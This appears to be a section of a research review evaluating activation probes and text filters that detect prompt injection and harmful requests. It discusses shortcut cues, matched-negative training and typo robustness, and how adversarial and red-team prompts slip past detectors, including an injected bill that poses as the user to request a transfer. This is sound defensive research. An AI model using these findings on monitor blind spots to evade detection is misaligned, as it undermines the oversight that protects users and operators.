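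One likely cause is that a probe can learn to recognise datasets. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets, and in 11 of the resulting 17 every prompt has the same label, so recognising one of those 11 is enough to label its prompts. Datasets are also easy to recognise, since a linear classifier identified the correct one 89.1% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features.

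Fomin looked for features that depend on a single dataset by retraining the classifier with one dataset left out at a time. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 lost more than half their weight in at least one retraining. But removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

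Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets, changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing those directions gave the worst overall result. It raised accuracy on one injection dataset by 21.4 points but lowered it on another by 34.4, so some of those directions evidently also help to detect attacks.

Shortcuts are not the only possible cause of the gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of one kind of attack, and a probe that had learned only genuine signs of attack might still miss that kind. The overall AUROC also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may be on different scales. The lower figure is still the better guide to how a probe will do on unfamiliar text, whatever the cause of the gap.

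### Passing the test without the model

A more direct check for a shortcut is to measure how well a classifier can do without any activations. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, did this for an agent that operates websites from screenshots and page text. They replayed 80 recorded tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, and planted an injection at one step of each task, either in a visible banner, in the page's underlying text or in the result of a tool call.

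The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool results. The comparison classifier used only four numbers: the step number, the total number of steps, the prompt length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. It scored 1.000 on both kinds of text injection.

That perfect score is partly an artefact. The difference in length is zero for every clean case and positive for every attacked one, so the rule "more than zero" always separates them. The probe had no clean version to compare with, and a deployed detector wouldn't either. The score therefore shows that the attacked and clean cases differed in length, but not that the probe used length.

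The evidence against the text probes is better. When Li and colleagues replaced each injection with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes tended to score the harmless text higher than the attack, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362. The probes seem to have learned to detect added text but little about its content.

For the banners, the researchers kept the position, colour and font and changed only the content:

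| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish attacks from gibberish, so its near-perfect headline score is not evidence that it responds to an attack's meaning. It scored the attack above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, which suggests some sensitivity to content. But the test had only 20 tasks and five harmless instructions, and the gibberish kept the attacks' punctuation and capitals. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish is wide, from 0.327 to 0.647.

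Kale and Vishwanath ran a larger test in October 2026, with six open-weight models and about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. They trained exposure probes the way Dong and colleagues did, which they call the standard method. A "moment" is a point just before the agent acts, and the negative examples are the moments of attacked runs without exposure.

Their comparison classifier used seven numbers, all available in deployment. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on the same applications as in training, and 0.91 to 0.96 on new applications. The standard probes had 0.97 to 1.00, so a classifier could match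 most of their apparent success without reading the model's internals.

Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. AgentDojo puts its injections in predictable places, such as a file that the task requires the agent to open, but real attacks needn't follow the same pattern. Moments when the agent has read only the user's request are always negative, which makes them easy to classify.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

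To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with other versions of the same moment. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that is stored in a file. The versions differ only in what the file contains:

| Version | Content of the file | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The bill, with a formatted message posing as the user and asking for a transfer to another account | Yes |
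| Plain-text attack | The bill, with the same request but no formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The ordinary bill | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The bill, with the same formatted message announcing that a planning review has moved to Friday | No |
| Harmless instruction | The bill, with a line asking people to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

Each clean twin comes from a separate run of the same task without an injection. The agent might have behaved differently in that run, so the researchers replayed clean runs from four models with the injections added. In 85–89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

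In familiar applications, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions at the default probability threshold of 0.5. Their scores did depend on the injection, since they usually scored an attack higher than its clean twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87.

These results are compatible. Suppose a probe scores the ordinary moments in the training data at −4, clean twins at +1 and attacks at +3. Every attack scores higher than its twin, but a threshold of zero flags both. Training on the standard data doesn't push the twins below zero, because the harmless examples in that data come from other stages of the task.

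### Training with matched negatives

The remedy is to add such cases to the training data. For every attack that used the formatted message, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean counterpart and a harmless look-alike. The formatting and the stage of the task now occur with both labels, so they are less useful as shortcuts. The researchers also added every moment from the clean runs, and the attacker's request as plain text so that the probe wouldn't learn to treat a lack of formatting as harmless. These additions came to roughly 2,000 to 2,500 examples per model, on top of more than 17,000 standard ones.

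They also changed the classifier to a more strongly regularised logistic regression. To separate the two effects, they trained the new classifier on the old data as well. In each cell below, the first figure is the median for familiar applications and the second the median for new ones:

| | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
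| Clean twins flagged | 80% / 70% | 59% / 39% | 17% / 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% / 94% | 95% / 81% | 11% / 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% / 82% | 81% / 58% | 33% / 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% / 95% | 97% / 89% | 96% / 58% |

In familiar applications, the repair barely reduces detection, and the new probe still flags 96% of plain-text attacks. It also raises fewer false alarms on harmless instructions, which is especially encouraging because no probe had trained on any. However, a third of these instructions still trigger an alarm, which would be a nuisance in a busy mailbox.

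Kale and Vishwanath also tested each addition separately, keeping the classifier and the layer fixed. The first three columns of results are for familiar applications:

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged in new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Plus clean moments from other stages | 45% | 94% | 80% | 83% |
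| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 76% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 60% |
| Plus plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 89% |
| Plus twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| Plus all of them and the other clean moments | 17% | 11% | 33% | 58% |

Clean twins mainly remove the probe's reliance on position, and look-alikes mainly remove its reliance on formatting. The same number of clean moments from other stages helped much less than the twins, so the twins' benefit comes from matching the attack and not merely from adding harmless data. The plain-text attacks helped little.

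Look-alikes also account for most of the drop in detection in new applications. A probe that can no longer use formatting has to recognise the request itself, and requests in a new application concern different tools and data. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker account, for instance one bank account for all the banking attacks, which may have made detection easier in familiar applications. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test the probe with new accounts.

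The repair only partly extends to other formats. All the look-alikes in training copied one attack template. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other templates, the new probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. That is better than the 92% flagged by the same classifier trained on standard data, but much worse than the 11% the new probe flagged in the format it had trained on. The researchers suggest training on look-alikes in every template.

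### Detection in new applications

The detection rate in new applications is low partly because the new probe scores everything lower there, so fewer attacks reach the threshold. To correct for this, Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of clean twins and measured the share of attacks it caught. Matched negatives raised that share from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 23% to 31% for Qwen3.5-9B. The share stayed at 91% for gpt-oss-20b and fell by 4 or 5 points for the two Nemotron models from NVIDIA. The method reliably reduces false alarms in new applications, but whether it also improves detection depends on the model. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

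The agent ignored many of the attacks that the probe missed. With the threshold set on the new application's normal traffic, the Qwen3.5-9B agent had obeyed 8% of the attacks the probe missed and 49% of those it caught. But not every model showed this difference. For Gemma-4-31B, both figures were 7%.

### Counting second checks

An injection probe often serves as the first stage of a cascade, so the cost of a false alarm is an unnecessary second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated this cost for a million tool outputs, of which 1% contain an attack. They compared the default threshold with two stricter ones, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs either from the training applications or from the application under test. The table gives medians for the number of second checks and for the share of successful attacks, those the agent obeyed, that the probe flags:

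| Applications and threshold | Standard probe | Matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, default | 315,000 checks, 100% | 74,000 checks, 99% |
| Familiar, 1% of training applications | 20,000 checks, 79% | 21,000 checks, 95% |
| Familiar, 1% of tested application | 18,000 checks, 86% | 31,000 checks, 94% |
| New, default | 290,000 checks, 100% | 41,000 checks, 88% |
| New, 1% of training applications | 60,000 checks, 80% | 37,000 checks, 82% |
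| New, 1% of tested application | 23,000 checks, 87% | 21,000 checks, 74% |

If each alarm takes one second to check, then at the default threshold in familiar applications, checking the standard probe's 315,000 alarms takes about 88 hours, and checking the new probe's takes about 21. Only 10,000 of the million outputs contain attacks, so at least 305,000 of the standard probe's alarms are false.

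Most of this difference disappears with a strict threshold. A clean twin is a normal tool output, so a threshold that flags only 1% of normal outputs must be above most clean twins' scores. In the earlier example, with twins at +1 and attacks at +3, a threshold of +2 would separate them perfectly, even though the probe still gives twins a suspiciously high score. Successful attacks tend to score high with every probe, so most of them stay above the threshold.

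The higher detection rate in familiar applications also comes more from the new classifier than from the new data. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe flagged 79% of successful attacks, while the new classifier flagged 91% when trained on standard data and 95% when trained with matched negatives. An operator who can set a strict threshold on the application's own traffic may therefore gain little from matched negatives. In new applications, with the threshold set this way, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks, compared with 74% for the classifier trained with matched negatives.

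The fault reappears when traffic contains kinds of text that were missing from the sample used to set the threshold. In familiar applications, with the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe still flagged 22% of look-alikes and the new one flagged 2%. Kale and Vishwanath also projected that, if a quarter of normal tool outputs in new applications contained a harmless instruction, the same kind of threshold would lead to 131,000 checks per million with the standard probe and 65,000 with the new one. Such text is common in real mailboxes but rare in AgentDojo.

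### Whether more training data answers the objection

Dong and colleagues had already replied to the earlier criticism by Li and colleagues, whose dataset of 80 tasks was so small that a probe could easily overfit it. They therefore trained their probe for Qwen3-8B on increasingly large samples and measured the difference between its AUROC on the training data and on their strictest test. As the samples grew, the difference shrank and the test AUROC rose, which they take as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts.

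This is good evidence against overfitting, but a shrinking difference doesn't rule out a shortcut that occurs in both the training and the test data. A probe that read only the position in the conversation would do about equally well on both, so the difference would be close to zero. The strict test changes the application and the wording, but AgentDojo's injections still appear at predictable moments and still make the tool output longer. The classifier with seven statistics had an AUROC of at least 0.91 in new applications for the same reason.

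The standard probes that flagged 80% of clean twins had each trained on more than 17,000 examples. More examples like these would only have strengthened the association between the cue and the label, but about 2,000 examples of the right kind removed most of the problem.

Exposure probes do detect something about the injection itself, but their scores on the standard test exaggerate how much. The probe for Qwen3-8B also worked on about 15,000 moments from two other agent benchmarks, so a shortcut peculiar to AgentDojo is less likely to be the whole explanation. In tests by Kale and Vishwanath, the standard probe for Qwen3-8B separated attacks from clean twins with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95, but the figure for Qwen3.5-9B was only 0.80.

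In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied the effect of more data after removing the easy cues. On several public safety datasets, a probe was already near its best score after 32 examples. On many such datasets, the words alone are enough to predict the label. Wu and Wei instead built pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. In their injection dataset, both examples in a pair put a request inside the same document or tool output, but only one request is harmful. The label is therefore whether the hidden request is harmful, not whether an injection is present.

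They define the error *E* as 1 − AUROC. For a model with *N* billion parameters and a probe trained on *D* examples, they found that

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *E*(*N*) is the lowest error the probe can reach with that model and *B* is a constant. On true and false statements, with the Qwen2.5 models, *E*(*N*) was 0.15 × *N*^−0.22 and *B* was 3,400. For a model with 7 billion parameters the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 examples, 0.897 with 100,000 and 0.902 with a million. More data helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, and beyond that point only a larger model lowers the error. Slow improvement like this is what one would expect on a hard test. A probe that is nearly perfect after a few dozen examples has probably found an easy cue.

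### Misspelled messages

A probe can also fail because of differences unrelated to attacks. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that classifies user messages as malicious or benign from the activation at the end of the message. They added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, so reporting AUROC alone would have hidden the drop in recall.

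Llama handles typos well. When asked for the capital of "Crance", it replied that the user probably meant France and answered Paris. But a wrong letter rotates the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average, with little change in its length. A 50° rotation moves the end of the vector by 2 sin 25°, or about 85% of its length, which is easily enough to change a linear probe's score. About ten tokens later, the rotation is less than 15% as large, so an error matters most when it is close to the token the probe reads.

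David and colleagues compared several remedies. Probes that pool scores over the whole message lost at most half a point of recall to these spelling errors. But when errors affected about half the words, probes with attention pooling or MultiMax lost nearly 4 points, and one that averaged over all tokens lost 17. Training the original probe on misspelled messages reduced its drop in recall from 12 points to 3.7.

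In Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, the best remedy for a probe that reads one token was to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and read the activation at the end of that text. The text only asks the model to reflect on the message and answer completely. After the probe reads the activation, the software discards this part of the computation, so the model answers as if the extra text were not there. The retrained probe had a recall of 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on misspelled ones. Zenity Labs tested the probes on only one model, though the activations of two others changed similarly in response to errors.

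Misspelling is still a smaller problem than unfamiliar data. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was only 38.9% on those that contained both kinds of message, before they added any misspellings. The extra text raised recall to 47.2%.

The wording of the added text can help a little more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used added text that asked the model to classify the message, and tested probes on datasets left out of training. This raised the average AUROC of a single-token probe by up to about 4 points compared with no added text. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked about as well as asking whether the message was malicious, so the gain seems to come from making the model classify something. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects real harmfulness. They cite *False Sense of Security* (2025),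 which reports probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data but had learned trigger words and instruction patterns.

### Tests for a credible evaluation

An evaluation of an injection probe should include at least these tests:

- **A classifier without the model.** It should use position, length and similar statistics, with the same training and test data as the probe. If it scores nearly as well, the test can't show that the probe detects injections.
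- **Clean twins.** The report should give the AUROC of attacks against their twins and the share of twins flagged at the threshold in use, because the first can look good while the second is terrible.
- **Look-alikes and harmless instructions.** The look-alikes should cover every attack format in the test, with sentences that don't appear in the training data.
- **Whole datasets or applications left out.** Each needs its own result, since an average can conceal one on which the probe catches nothing.
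- **A threshold chosen without test labels.** At that threshold, the report should give the number of false alarms and the share of successful attacks caught. It should also say how the false alarms change when the traffic contains more instructions.
- **Ordinary errors in the text.** Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the figure to compare, with and without the errors.
- **Uncertainty based on tasks.** Moments from one run resemble each other, so counting them as independent makes results look too certain. Kale and Vishwanath resampled whole tasks instead. For Gemma-4-31B in familiar applications, their new probe caught 92% of successful attacks, with a 95% interval from 59% to 100%.

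## Probes compared with black-box filters

Even a careful evaluation of a probe does not show whether a text filter would have done better on the same cases. Several studies have tested both, but one detector can outperform the other because it had better training data, a looser threshold or a test that suited it. Such a result is weak evidence about whether activations are a better basis for detection than text.

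In the earliest comparison, Abdelnabi and colleagues reported in 2024 that TaskTracker outperformed Prompt Guard and Prompt Shields, a proprietary classifier. Their test counted any instruction in the external text as an injection, including ordinary programming exercises. A filter trained to recognise attacks is unlikely to flag a request for a short piece of code, so some of TaskTracker's lead probably comes from this broad definition of injection.

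### How the false-alarm rate changes the result

Fomin also compared the Llama 3.1 8B probes from the leave-one-dataset-out tests with several text detectors. The main text detectors were Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 (a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to recognise unsafe conversations) and Llama 3.1 8B itself, with a prompt asking it to judge whether the input was safe. These detectors raise false alarms at different rates, so Fomin moved the probe's threshold to match each one in turn:

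| Harmless prompts flagged | Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Password extraction caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
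| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At the two higher false-positive rates, the probe caught far more indirect injections than the text detectors. At the strictest rate, 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe. Fomin writes in the summary that probes beat all three detectors on indirect injections at matched false-positive rates, but the figures support this only for Llama Guard 3 and the judge. Llama Guard 3 was much better on harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect.

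The Enron emails dataset may explain much of the probe's weakness at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the more realistic setting where attacks are rare. It produced about 63% of the probe's false alarms at the default threshold. Reaching 0.4% overall probably requires a threshold high enough that almost none of these emails are flagged, and the probe would then miss many attacks. An operator whose application never handles email could use a lower threshold, but email is one of the main places where an agent encounters injections.

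Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction is weak evidence that it recognises attacks. Every prompt in that collection contains the same system message about a secret password, and none is harmless, so a filter that flagged the system message would score 100% without recognising any attacks. The text detectors' developers may also have trained them on some of these public datasets, whereas Fomin excluded each test dataset from the probe's training data.

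Fomin found that the input formats of Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have no place for tool definitions, so neither filter has a score on InjecAgent, the set of poisoned tool results. At a false-positive rate of 4.4%, the probe caught 94.5% of the InjecAgent attacks and the judge caught 21.5%. An operator could still give a text filter the tool result on its own, so the missing scores don't show that such filters can't protect agents. The probe's success depends heavily on the model it reads.

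Two open detectors built specifically for prompt injection either did worse on indirect attacks or raised far too many false alarms. ProtectAI's detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but only 8% of indirect injections, and it flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught over 99.9% of indirect injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it unusable.

The judge's score depends heavily on its instructions. Fomin tried four versions on about 10,000 indirect injections and harmless prompts:

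| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, told about indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, given three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe, default threshold | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Explaining indirect injection in the judge's prompt doubled the share of attacks it caught and reduced its false alarms, so a comparison that uses only one judge prompt can be badly misleading. With three examples in its prompt, the judge had almost the same false-positive rate as the probe but caught 22 percentage points fewer attacks. Both detectors use Llama 3.1 8B, so a better underlying model doesn't explain the difference. But the probe was trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts, while the judge was given only three examples. An 8-billion-parameter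 model is also a weak judge by current standards.

### Detectors with the same training data

Kale and Vishwanath removed the difference in training data. Beside their probes they trained a very simple text classifier, which counts the words and word pairs in the newest tool output. It gives more weight to those that occur in few outputs, and a logistic regression turns the weighted counts into a score. Both detectors learned from the same AgentDojo runs with matched negatives, and both used the same rules for setting thresholds, with the strict ones meant to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. The figures are medians over six models:

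| Test | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications: successful attacks caught, threshold from training applications | 95% | 100% |
| Familiar applications: successful attacks caught, threshold from tested application | 94% | 96% |
| New applications: successful attacks caught, threshold from training applications | 82% | 38% |
| New applications: successful attacks caught, threshold from tested application | 74% | 87% |
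| Familiar applications: plain-text attacks flagged, default threshold | 96% | 85% |
| New applications: plain-text attacks flagged, default threshold | 58% | 0% |
| Familiar applications: harmless instructions flagged, default threshold | 33% | 11% |

In familiar applications, a text classifier that counts words detects attacks about as well as a probe that reads the model's activations, and it raises fewer false alarms on harmless instructions. In new applications, which method does better depends on the data used to set the threshold. The classifier still ranked attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.92. But its scores were so low that, at the default threshold, it flagged no plain-text attacks, clean twins or look-alikes. A threshold carried over from the training applications was therefore too high for most attacks. After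 the researchers reset the threshold using the new application's traffic, the classifier caught more successful attacks than the probe did.

An operator can reset a threshold like this using only a sample of normal traffic, without examples of attacks. The probe's advantage is greatest on the first day in a new application, or where traffic changes too often for the operator to keep adjusting the threshold.

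AgentDojo's attacks reuse six fixed templates, which makes the test easier for a word-count classifier. It can learn a template's wording in one application and recognise it in another. On plain-text attacks without formatting, the classifier's AUROC in new applications was 0.78, and the probe's was 0.85. Real attackers can choose any wording, so the plain-text results are probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. Kale and Vishwanath didn't compare the probe with a stronger text detector such as Prompt Guard.

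Cunningham and colleagues compared their weapons probe, which reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, with two much stronger text classifiers. One was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other came from a model about a third its size. All three detectors learned from largely the same exchanges, though the probe used only about a quarter of them because more didn't help. Each detector's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. The probe's training labels were probabilities from a classifier built on Sonnet 4, but yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

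On the 7,000 recorded attempts to extract dangerous information, the probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku. This is the best evidence that a probe can match a good specialised filter, because the probe and the classifiers had nearly the same training data and threshold rule.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the detector based on Haiku. Setting both to the same false-positive rate on WildChat didn't prevent this, because most WildChat conversations have nothing to do with science. The two detectors look nearly equal in the main comparison, but the one based on Haiku would be better for a chemistry student.

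The choice of attacks may have favoured the probe. Before introducing the probe, Cunningham and colleagues describe red-teaming in which testers worked against text classifiers. If the recorded attacks came from similar exercises, the testers had been able to adapt to text classifiers but not to a probe.

### Specialised probes and general-purpose models

Other studies compare a probe trained for one task with a language model that is prompted for the task but not trained on it. Operators could realistically face this choice, since they can write a prompt in an afternoon. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of activations, because the probe has also learned from thousands of labelled examples.

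Kramár and colleagues compared their cyber probes with three Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. They tuned each probe's threshold on the weighted error described earlier, while the Gemini models answered a fixed prompt with a direct verdict and had no threshold to adjust. Eight other prompts did not perform significantly better. They also set Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning budget to its minimum.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
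|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% | 25.50% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% | 55.41% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% | 27.41% |
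| Weighted test error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% |

Flash had the lowest weighted error, and the selected probe came between Pro and Flash Lite. Another version of the probe had an error of 2.50%, which is also worse than Flash and Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the order of Flash, Pro and the probe is uncertain. The evidence does support the claim that a probe using a tiny fraction of the computation came close to Flash on this mixture of tests.

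The published weighted errors also do not match the stated formula, which gives each miss rate a weight of 5. They closely match the individual rates if that weight is 2. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% for Flash, 4.1% for Pro, 4.2% for the selected probe and 6.7% for Flash Lite. The order stays the same, but Flash's lead over the probe grows from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

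The individual rows are more useful than the total for choosing a detector. Flash flagged about 21 of the 149 short security questions and the probe about 10, so the probe would interrupt security professionals less often. Flash was much better at detecting attacks that built up over several turns. Flash Lite missed over half the long attacks, so a text filter can also fail on long prompts.

The Iris Cyber Probe had a larger advantage over its competitors. Alfano and colleagues compared it with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each of which gave every chunk a score from 0 to 100 in a single call. They set all the thresholds on the same validation conversations, aiming to flag at most 1% or 5% of the harmless ones. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful cases caught and the second is the share of harmless cases flagged:

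| Test and setting | Iris probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks, 1% | 65.0% / 1.59% | 27.7% / 0.85% | 36.8% / 1.57% | 13.9% / 0.41% |
| Chunks, 5% | 93.1% / 10.83% | 72.7% / 7.21% | 60.6% / 5.11% | 52.0% / 3.47% |
| Whole conversations, 1% | 80.2% / 0.98% | 64.9% / 1.22% | 73.3% / 1.33% | 40.1% / 0.46% |
| Whole conversations, 5% | 94.1% / 5.44% | 92.6% / 5.85% | 90.7% / 5.27% | 85.8% / 4.75% |
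| Isolated requests, 1% | 67.6% / 2.00% | 57.6% / 0.13% | 62.2% / 0.27% | 52.7% / 0.13% |
| Isolated requests, 5% | 78.7% / 5.73% | 75.5% / 2.93% | 76.7% / 3.33% | 74.8% / 2.27% |

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. At those thresholds the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, although some of these seem to have been mislabeled. The comparison is cleaner at the stricter setting, where the probe and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged almost the same share of harmless chunks, but the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and GLM caught 36.8%.

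The probe's advantage over Kimi K3 was largest in detecting harmful assistance from the model. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 92.4% of chunks with harmful assistance, compared with 67.5% for Kimi K3. For harmful requests, the figures were 94.7% and 84.9%. The two performed almost equally on whole conversations, so the probe was mainly better at locating the harm within a conversation.

Training probably explains much of this. The probe learned from over a million chunks labelled by the same process as the test, while the general-purpose models were only given the policy in a prompt. A simpler probe that scored each token separately also beat all three models at finding harmful chunks, so the advantage doesn't depend on Iris's recurrent network. Alfano and colleagues point out that a probe can outperform a single call to a language model without outperforming the slower process that produced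 its labels. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same chunks would be a fairer comparison. In the Anthropic comparison, where the text classifiers did have such training, the probe did not outperform the better one.

The test conditions helped the text monitors by giving each a complete chunk with its boundaries marked, whereas the probe had to score tokens as they arrived. But the monitors' whole-number scores hurt them, because many conversations tied and the researchers couldn't always set a threshold that used the full allowance of false alarms.

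On isolated requests, the text monitors did slightly better when false alarms had to be rare. The test included 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 15 of the harmless questions, GLM flagged two, and the other two models flagged one each. The probe also caught more attacks, so its threshold was effectively looser. Over false-positive rates up to 10%, the probe's restricted AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.877 to 0.893 for the text monitors. These differences are small, and the one between the probe and Kimi K3 is within the uncertainty.

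The probe also raised more false alarms than the text monitors in harmless coding sessions. At the 5% setting, it flagged about 18 of 3,217 sessions, while DeepSeek flagged three, Kimi K3 one and GLM none. The text monitors had an easier task because they evaluated each session as a whole, with thresholds calibrated for whole sessions, whereas the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

### Whether the detectors make the same mistakes

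Two detectors with equal accuracy may fail on different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their detectors ranked the recorded attacks, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of attacks and *d* is the difference between the two ranks that an attack receives. Suppose one text classifier ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* is 0.9. If a probe ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, its squared differences from the first classifier add up to 10, so *ρ* is 0.5.

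The probe correlated less with the Haiku classifier than the two text classifiers did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses information that complements what the text classifiers use, even though all three learned from the same kind of data. This is plausible, but the correlation covers every attack, including those that all the detectors catch easily, so it measures overlap in their misses only indirectly. The two text classifiers are also fine-tuned language models from one developer, so a text classifier of a different design might disagree with them as much as the probe does. Testing the combined system is necessary to determine whether the disagreement is useful.

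The Gemini results also suggest that the selected probe and Flash have different weaknesses. Both missed 8.58% of short attacks, but several other tests showed wide gaps, some favoring the probe and others favoring Flash.

### Attacks meant to get past a detector

The largest of these differences concern adversarial prompts. Kramár and colleagues used two collections, one made with jailbreaks that were already public and one that a language model had written for the study:

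| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Selected design with MultiMax pooling | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.64% | 41.76% |

Of these six detectors, the selected probe missed the fewest known jailbreaks but the most red-team prompts. Tests using only public jailbreaks would have made it look the most robust. The same design with a different pooling rule missed about half as many red-team prompts and came close to Flash, so the weakness isn't inherent in reading activations. None of the detectors did well, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

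Dong and colleagues' exposure probes for prompt injection kept their high AUROCs when an attacker rewrote injections to fool the agent rather than the probes. In a second test, the attack targeted the signal the probes read, and the AUROCs were 1.000 for Qwen3-8B and 0.956 for Gemma-4-31B. These are good results, but AUROC doesn't measure how many attacks would have stayed below a threshold in use.

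Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe on recorded attacks by an automated red-teaming agent from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Against Beam without the probe, 8.27% of the agent's attempts had succeeded. When the researchers replayed these conversations with the probe at the 5% setting, only 0.56% of attempts had succeeded and remained unflagged by the end of the model's turn. Most of the alarms came before the answer began.

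By that measure the probe caught about 93% of the successful attempts. The result looks less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacking agent found at least one successful attack for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours, and for 16 of those 77 the probe missed at least one. The agent also received no feedback from the probe, and an attacker who could see which attempts were flagged might find more that evade it.

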